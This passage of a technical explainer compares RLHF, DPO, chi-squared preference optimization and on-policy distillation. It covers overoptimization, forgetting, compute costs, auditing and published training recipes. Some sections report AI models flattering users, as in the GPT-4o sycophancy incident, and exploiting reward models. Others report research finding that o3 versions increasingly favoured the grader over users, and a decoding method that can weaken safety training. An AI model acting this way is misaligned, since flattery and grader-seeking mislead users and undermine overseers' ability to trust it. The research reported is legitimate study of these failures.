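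The light tails leave a puzzle, because with independent errors they should rule out overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues observed it anyway. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence is what fails, since the features that produce a large error may also make a response bad. Errors need not even be biased to do harm. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact except on middling responses, with V between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors with a larger variance. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses with lucky errors. However high the score, average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection also favours the upper end of the middling range.)

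The theorem from Kwa and colleagues also shows only that bad policies with low KL exist. Training has to discover the extreme responses before it can favour them, and they think ordinary training with a fixed β is more likely to increase reward and KL together. They worry more about methods that aim for a fixed KL, like Ziegler's adaptive β. When KL is held near a target, making the rare exploits more extreme may raise the measured reward more than improving ordinary responses would.

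### A stronger penalty

The KL penalty charges for the logarithm of the probability ratio, and a logarithm grows slowly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is too weak for offline training and that the chi-squared divergence is a better measure of the risk. Let e be the reward model's error on a response. Its average size over the policy's responses satisfies

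E_π[ |e| ] = E_ref[ (π/π_ref) · |e| ] ≤ √( C · E_ref[e²] ), where C = E_π[ π/π_ref ]

The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. C is a coverage constant for the policy, equal to 1 when the policy matches the reference, and the chi-squared divergence is C − 1 up to a constant factor. So the reward model is accurate on the policy's responses if it is accurate on the reference's responses and C is small.

KL divergence provides no such guarantee. In an earlier example, a policy with a divergence of two nats assigned 10% probability to a response that the reference produces once in ten billion samples. For that policy, C is about 100 million.

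Under the KL penalty, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by up to exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. Under the penalty that Huang and colleagues use, the factor is at most about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is roughly 22,000 under the KL penalty and 11 under theirs.

Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss. Where DPO has log z, with z = π/π_ref, χPO has

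z + log z

and it also limits how large the difference between the two responses can get. The new z comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm stays because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the step that turns a reward into a policy then fails.

In one of their examples, a prompt has four responses. Two are rare, one good and one bad. Training can choose between only two rewards, which differ only in which rare response is the good one. The dataset has 100 pairs drawn from the reference, and there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in it. In that case, both rewards fit the data equally well. The table shows the result at β = 0.1 if training selects the wrong reward.

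| | Safe (true reward 0.5) | Good (1) | Bad (0) | Useless (0) | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference** | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.490 | 0.26 |
| **DPO** | 0.401 | 0.000 | 0.596 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| **χPO** | 0.934 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.47 |

The DPO policy gives most of its probability to a bad response that no labeller saw, and does worse than the reference. With the same wrong reward, χPO mostly chooses the response that the data supports. DPO can do better with a larger β, and reaches a mean reward of 0.42 at β = 0.2. But Huang and colleagues prove that in harder versions of this problem no β lets DPO do well, and that adding a supervised loss does not always solve the problem.

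The guarantee for χPO limits how far it can fall short of any other policy. With n preference pairs, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C grows as the data's coverage of that other policy worsens. The data has to cover only that one policy well, whereas guarantees for DPO require good coverage of every policy that training could produce.

The bound rests on demanding conditions: the labels must follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the pairs must come from the reference, and the language model must be able to represent the best policy under the new penalty. The best β depends on C, which developers do not know in advance. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

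Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| **0.005** | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the best setting, the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error, but a poor choice of β or too much training harms χPO much less. χPO still lost 8.5 points between the first and fourth passes at β = 0.05, so the stronger penalty reduced overoptimization without eliminating it.

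### Small drifts in the wrong direction

Even a strict penalty allows a policy to change its manner, because doing so can add very little KL. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes this behaviour partly to an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new signal weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations and small-scale user tests had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

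OpenAI's account does not give a KL divergence for the update or discuss a KL penalty, so the size of the drift is unknown, but it could have been small. Suppose the reference flatters the user in 10% of its responses and the new policy does so in 90%, with no other change. The divergence is 1.76 nats, compared with the 69 nats that Song and colleagues measured after DPO training. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes this change if flattering responses score just 0.44 higher than the rest. A penalty strong enough to prevent it would also prevent most useful changes of the same size.

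The problem has to be fixed in the reward. Like the hearts in Meta's experiment, the users' ratings captured only part of what makes a response good.

A policy may also learn to aim at the grader's approval in general. This is hard to detect, because a model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to help its users behave alike whenever the grader and the users want the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates them by changing the model's beliefs, using fine-tuning on synthetic documents that present invented facts as true. The documents describe a grader who wants one thing and users or developers who want another, and the researchers observe whose preference the model follows. The contrast is needed because, if the documents said only that the grader prefers one style of Python code, a model might adopt that style because it inferred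 that users like it too.

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported running this kind of test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) offers a mathematical account of why such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

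The o3 versions all came from the same run, so comparing them cannot show what adding or removing a KL penalty would do. A penalty may not help much, because it applies to the policy's responses to training prompts. If pleasing the grader and helping the user lead to the same responses there, both incur the same penalty. The difference appears only on prompts where the two goals conflict, and training may not include any.

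### Forgetting

The KL penalty has a stronger case as a protection against forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new task. But on-policy training seems to provide some of this protection even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which they ran with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model for picking up a can. At the same performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their old abilities. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses in old abilities.

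The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new policies on prompts from the new task. This is useful because nobody can test a language model on everything it might have forgotten. In a small experiment, the researchers trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and measured what it forgot about images of clothing. The forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the reverse KL, the form in the RLHF penalty, explained 93%. For the language models, the forward KL explained 71%.

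In the digit experiment, any even digit was a correct answer for an even image, so many policies were equally accurate. The researchers worked out which perfectly accurate policy was closest to the original network and used it to label data for supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. In this test, the choice of target mattered more than the direction of the KL, which counts against Lambert's suggestion that supervised fine-tuning forgets more because it minimises a forward KL.

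To find out which feature of reinforcement learning limits the drift, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions:

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| **Offline** | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

Both on-policy methods drifted less and forgot less than both offline ones. Lai and colleagues (2025) had found the same advantage for reinforcement learning but credited it to learning from wrong answers. REINFORCE kept the advantage without learning from wrong answers, which contradicts that explanation, at least on this task. SimPO's result suggests that offline preference training may share the weakness of supervised fine-tuning, but it is not a direct test of DPO because SimPO has no reference policy and its wrong answers came from another model.

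Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions and with a reward of 1 or 0, policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model among those that always answer correctly. If the model can represent any distribution, this policy is the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out. The optimal policy under a KL penalty approaches the same policy as the penalty's weight goes to zero.

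In practice, training does not always reach the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, the models that collapsed to a single answer drifted further from the reference model than they needed to. InstructGPT also lost some abilities during PPO despite its KL penalty.

Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why drift on a new task damages unrelated abilities. They did not test the largest models, or reinforcement learning on stale data, which is now common in asynchronous systems. The advantage they found for on-policy training is relative to offline training on other data, and a long run without a KL penalty can still move a policy far from its starting point.

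## Cost, stability and control in practice

On-policy training usually needs more memory, compute and engineering than DPO, but it lets developers watch how the policy changes and adjust the training objective along the way.

### Memory

A model's memory use depends mainly on whether training changes its weights. A frozen model needs only its weights, which at 16-bit precision take 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 GB for 7 billion parameters. A model in training also needs a gradient for every parameter, which takes another 14 GB, and the optimiser's state. According to *RAST* (2025), Adam typically keeps two 32-bit numbers per parameter, which here take 56 GB. The total is 84 GB, six times as much as for a frozen model.

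The table applies this to each method, with every model at 7 billion parameters.

| | Trained models | Frozen models | Weights | Gradients | Optimiser state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 56 GB | 28 GB | 112 GB | 196 GB |
| **GRPO** | Policy | Reference, reward | 42 GB | 14 GB | 56 GB | 112 GB |
| **DPO** | Policy | Reference | 28 GB | 14 GB | 56 GB | 98 GB |
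| **DPO, stored reference probabilities** | Policy | None | 14 GB | 14 GB | 56 GB | 84 GB |

Real systems need more memory than this because they also store intermediate results while processing a batch, and many keep a 32-bit copy of the trained weights, which adds 28 GB per trained model. On-policy systems also need memory to generate responses, often for a second copy of the policy plus a cache that grows as each response gets longer.

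The value model accounts for the whole difference in memory use between PPO and GRPO. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that it also doubles the compute needed for the training step. When a program computes the reward and there is no KL penalty, GRPO needs only the policy, so by this count it takes as little memory as the form of DPO that uses the least.

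Storing the reference model's log-probabilities halves the memory for DPO's weights but cuts total memory by only 14%. *Tulu 3* (2024) still found this useful when training a 70-billion-parameter model. It also processed the preferred and rejected responses separately, instead of joining them into one batch of twice the size as the usual implementation does.

Many systems move the optimiser state to the computer's main memory, which reduces GPU memory use to 84 GB for PPO and 28 GB for the DPO setup that needs the least memory. Another option is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) used LoRA for all its PPO runs and cited "extreme cost" as the reason for not training the full models.

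### Why generation dominates

A policy writes one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all 14 GB of weights for each token. At 3 terabytes per second, roughly the memory bandwidth of an H100 GPU, each read takes about 4.7 milliseconds, so a 10,000-token response takes at least 47 seconds. A training step, by contrast, can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. Generating many responses at once lets them share each read of the weights, but it doesn't make the longest response finish any sooner.

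*OpenRLHF* (2024) measured generation at 80% of PPO's training time for Llama 2 7B. Reasoning models write much longer responses, so they need more computing for generation. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe training an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They used 20 eight-GPU machines for generation and 8 for training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting for data. The team estimates that generation took about 5 times as much computing as training, although these figures imply about 10 times.

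Response lengths also vary widely. In the Olmo 3 run, responses averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000. If each machine had waited for its whole batch to finish, up to 54% of the generation capacity would have been wasted. The team avoided this by starting a new response whenever one finished.

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid waiting for long responses to finish. They freeze a value model trained to predict whether a mathematics solution will be correct, and use its predictions as the reward, even for unfinished solutions. With a length limit that cut off about half of the responses, this method did better than ordinary PPO under the same limit and used 19% fewer GPU-hours. However, the value model came from an earlier PPO run with about 560,000 checked solutions.

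DPO needs no generation during training, and the Olmo 3 figures show how much this can save. After first releasing the 32-billion-parameter model, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. This extension alone took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the team's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Each DPO job used 64 GPUs, and a full sweep of learning rates finished in about 18 hours, so one job cost at most about $2,300.

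The two stages did different work, however, so this comparison doesn't measure the difference in cost between RLHF and DPO on the same task. The reinforcement learning stage covered mathematics and programming as well as chat, with very long responses. DPO also needs a model to generate response pairs, but developers can generate them once and reuse them in every run.

Generating samples does not always take most of the hardware in reinforcement learning. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model, and used 12 GPUs for training and 4 for generation in the reinforcement learning stage. The DPO stage used 8 GPUs.

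### The cost of labels

RLHF and DPO can start from the same human comparisons, so the first batch of labels costs the same for both. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that comparisons are cheaper to collect than the expert demonstrations used in SFT. A reward model trained on the first batch can score any number of new responses for only the cost of running it, while DPO needs a label for every new pair. But RLHF also needs fresh comparisons when the policy drifts to responses that the reward model scores inaccurately.

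Verifiable rewards don't need raters, but someone has to supply a correct answer or a set of tests for each prompt. AI raters are cheaper than people, but the trained model inherits the AI's biases, as Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* points out.

The Olmo 3 team built preference pairs for its reasoning models without a rater. For each prompt, it took the preferred response from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model usually answers better. A development version with 7 billion parameters averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on the preferred responses lowered this to 64.5, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The preferred responses were no longer good enough to imitate, but the model still learned from how they differed from the rejected ones. Such labels cost almost nothing, but they reflect which model is stronger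 rather than what people want.

### Signs of failure

| | Failure | What developers check |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | The value model predicts badly | Explained variance |
| | Samples are stale | Probability ratios between the current policy and the one that wrote the responses |
| | The generation and training software disagree | Both programs' log-probabilities for the same text and weights |
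| | The policy collapses or becomes erratic | Entropy, response length |
| | The policy exploits the reward | Scores from a judge not used in training, samples read by people |
| **DPO** | β or the learning rate is wrong | KL divergence and quality of newly sampled responses |
| | Training runs too long | Benchmark scores of saved checkpoints |
| | Preferred responses become less likely | Log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, plotted separately |
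| | The dataset is unlike the policy's own writing | Log-probabilities of its responses under the reference |

Explained variance is 1 minus the variance of the value model's errors divided by the variance of the actual rewards. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. In the PPO run that supplied Li and colleagues' value model, it rose from −32, where the errors had 33 times the variance of the rewards, to about 0.55.

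A value model can score well on explained variance just by recognising hard problems. Given only the first 256 tokens of each solution, their value model ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one about 96% of the time, but it did little better than chance when both solutions were to the same problem. Even so, explained variance was a useful warning sign because it closely tracked the model's ability to rank solutions to the same problem.

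In the team's early runs, which took 2 to 16 gradient steps on each batch, entropy either collapsed towards zero or kept drifting upward. With one step on the full batch, PPO trained stably for hundreds of steps, so they attribute PPO's reputation for instability to repeated updates on each batch rather than to the value model. They also set PPO's λ to 1, which avoids bias from the value model.

DPO failures are harder to see during training because the loss can look fine while the responses get worse. Teams usually guard against this by training several versions and comparing their responses. Good settings do not always carry over between models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than an earlier recipe for Llama 3.1. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the team tried five rates between 0.0000008 and 0.0000025, and 0.000002 worked best. The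 Olmo 3 team also varied the size of the dataset, because stopping early mattered for good results.

### Steering the policy

In on-policy training, developers can change the reward without collecting new responses. If they add the scores of several reward models, as Meta did for helpfulness, safety and hearts, the weights set the trade-off between them. They can also set a limit. Suppose c is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and the developers want at most 10% of responses to be unsafe. They replace the reward with

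r(x, y) − μ · c(x, y)

and after each batch they raise μ if the unsafe share is above 10% and lower it otherwise. This works like Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive β.

For example, suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, an unsafe one with a reward of 2 and a safe one with a reward of 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the unsafe response 73% of the time. With the limit, μ settles at about 3.2 and the unsafe share falls to 10%. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the classifier that supplies c.

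On-policy training produces a running estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Developers can save the policy at regular intervals and release a version saved before quality began to fall, without deciding in advance how far the policy should drift.

Developers using DPO control a model's behavior mainly by changing the response pairs. When the Olmo 3 team wanted a chat model that gave shorter answers, they adjusted the lengths of responses in the preference data. This is simple, but changing the data can have unintended effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agreed with users. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and the later reinforcement learning stage did not remove the problem. Training only on pairs made from a stronger and a weaker model raised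 the rate more than training only on pairs chosen by a GPT judge. The paper describes the data as neutral, so someone reading the pairs could easily have missed the problem.

### Changing β after training

Finding a good β normally means training a policy for each value. Liu and colleagues show how to approximate other values from a single trained policy. If π* is the optimal policy at β, the formula for π* implies that the optimal policy at β/λ is proportional to

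π_ref(y|x) · ( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^λ

Raising the ratio to the power λ multiplies the implicit reward by λ. At λ = 0 the result is the reference policy, at λ = 1 it is the trained policy, and at λ = 2 it is the policy for half the original β. In the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy at β = 1 has probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Setting λ = 2 gives 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, which is the optimum for β = 0.5.

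Applying this to whole responses would require a sum over all of them, so decoding-time realignment (DeRa) applies it to one token at a time. A language model computes a score called a logit for each possible next token and turns these scores into probabilities. DeRa runs both models and samples from the mixed logits

λ · (trained policy's logits) + (1 − λ) · (reference's logits)

The token-by-token version is an approximation. Suppose the reference is equally likely to start with token a or b. After a, the reward is 2 or 0 with equal probability, and after b it is always 1.43. At β = 1 the optimal policy also starts with token a 50% of the time, so DeRa leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged for any λ. But the optimal policy at β = 0.5 starts with token a 61% of the time, because a smaller β gives more weight to the possible reward of 2.

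In experiments, DeRa's output was still very similar to that of models retrained at the corresponding β. The researchers also applied DeRa to Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO, and asked it how to make a fake credit card. The model gave instructions at λ = 0 and advised against it at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it refused, but its text became increasingly garbled.

DeRa doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Developers can avoid this by using DeRa only to find a promising β and then retraining at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to imitate the mixture. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the idea to diffusion models, which generate images. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also adjusts the reference's sampling temperature, aiming to reduce reward exploitation.

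These methods work with policies trained with either RLHF or DPO. They also let anyone who has both models weaken the effect of the safety training, so a company that offers λ as a setting has to limit its range.

### What an auditor can inspect

After an RLHF run, an auditor may be able to examine the human comparisons, the reward model, and logs of the rewards, KL estimates and sampled responses. The reward model is especially useful because an auditor can test it without running the policy, for example by checking whether it scores flattery above honest criticism. The logs are also useful because the final policy depends on which responses it sampled during training.

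DPO doesn't produce a separate reward model, but its dataset contains every response it trained on. An auditor with the policy and the reference model can compute the implicit reward of any response, although this reward scores new responses less accurately than a separate reward model does. The fixed dataset makes it easier to trace a behaviour to its source. In the sycophancy study, for example, the researchers retrained the model on separate parts of the data and compared the results.

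Few developers publish enough for this kind of work. The Allen Institute releases its data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* could repeat the later stages of OLMo 2's training with some of the data replaced and compare the result with a control.

### Published recipes

Many developers have used both DPO and reinforcement learning on the same model. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how the published recipes have changed:

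| | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| **InstructGPT (2022)** | SFT, reward modelling, PPO |
| **Llama 3 (2024)** | Six rounds, each with reward modelling, SFT on the best of several samples, and DPO |
| **Tülu 3 (2024), Olmo 3 (2025)** | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (2025)** | SFT, reinforcement learning for reasoning, SFT on selected samples, more reinforcement learning |
| **GLM-5 (2026)** | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agents and for general use |
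| **MiMo-V2-Flash (2026)** | SFT, separate training of about six specialist models, on-policy distillation into one |

Olmo 3 gives some evidence about what each stage contributes. On a set of benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.1 after SFT. Adding DPO raised the average to 72.7, adding RLVR instead raised it to 71.9, and DPO followed by RLVR raised it to 74.1. These are single runs, but the combined gain of 4.0 points is close to the 4.4-point sum of the separate gains. The stages also helped with different skills. On one test of precise instruction following, DPO lowered the score from 77.9 to 75.9, and RLVR then raised it to 82.3.

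Ettinger and colleagues used no KL penalty in their RLVR stage and report that this did not cause overoptimization or instability. This is notable because not all the rewards were verifiable; a language model graded the responses for general chat.

In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers says that DPO has largely disappeared from the leading open recipes since DeepSeek-R1. Most developers now include preferences in the reward for reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert suggests that DPO is most useful after SFT on other models' outputs, which leaves small flaws that DPO can correct. Developers who generate more of their SFT data with their own models gain less from it. He still expects DPO to be a cheap way to improve a new recipe.

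Neither of them presents this as settled. Timbers thinks some of these changes are based more on fashion than on careful testing. He points to Nemotron 3 Super, a 2026 NVIDIA model that went through several rounds of reinforcement learning and then a traditional RLHF stage, which brought large gains.

### Where the computing goes

Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of computing, but this is not evidence of a return to RLHF. In estimates Lambert presented in December 2026, pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training grew to more than half. In his comparison of individual models, reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, more than 1.7 times as many for Beam in October 2026, and an estimated 4 times as many for Inkling 2 Small in November.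 These ratios overstate reinforcement learning's share of the calculations, because GPUs do fewer calculations per hour when generating text.

Most of this growth comes from tasks with checkable results, especially from training agents, which act over many steps. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) cites a production run at Microsoft AI in which the median attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering, compared with two minutes and one turn for instruction following. Language models that grade responses require additional computing, as does monitoring, which OpenAI said took about 20% as much computing as generating the monitored text.

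### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation looks like RLHF from the outside, since the policy being trained, called the student, writes its own responses. But the signal comes from a teacher model instead of a reward model. At each token, training lowers the reverse KL divergence of the student from the teacher:

KL( π(·|x, y_{<t}) || π_teacher(·|x, y_{<t}) )

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the log-ratio of teacher to student is −1.6, so the update makes that token less likely. The student gets a signal like this for every token, whereas a reward model usually gives one score for the whole response.

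For whole responses, the method is a special case of the RLHF objective. Take β = 1 and use log( π_teacher / π_ref ) as the reward. The objective is then

E_{y∼π}[ log( π_teacher(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] − KL( π || π_ref ) = −KL( π || π_teacher )

This reward is the teacher's implicit reward from DPO, and the reference model cancels out. Human preferences therefore influence the student only if they influenced the teacher.

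Developers use the method to combine specialists. Training one model on mathematics, programming and agent tasks together can eventually improve one ability at the expense of another, so they train a separate teacher model for each field and then send each of the student model's responses to the relevant teacher. Lambert and Timbers credit MiMo-V2-Flash with introducing this multi-teacher version, which DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra extended to more than ten teachers. Not every leading recipe uses it; Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 combines three specialists through SFT on their reasoning and then runs more reinforcement learning.

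On-policy distillation works less well when the teacher and student have different writing styles. Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers had this problem because they built the teachers and student in parallel, with different SFT data. They suspect that the student's responses were too unfamiliar for the teachers to evaluate reliably. They distilled in two rounds with refreshed teachers, but the student still scored somewhat below the relevant specialist teacher on most benchmarks.
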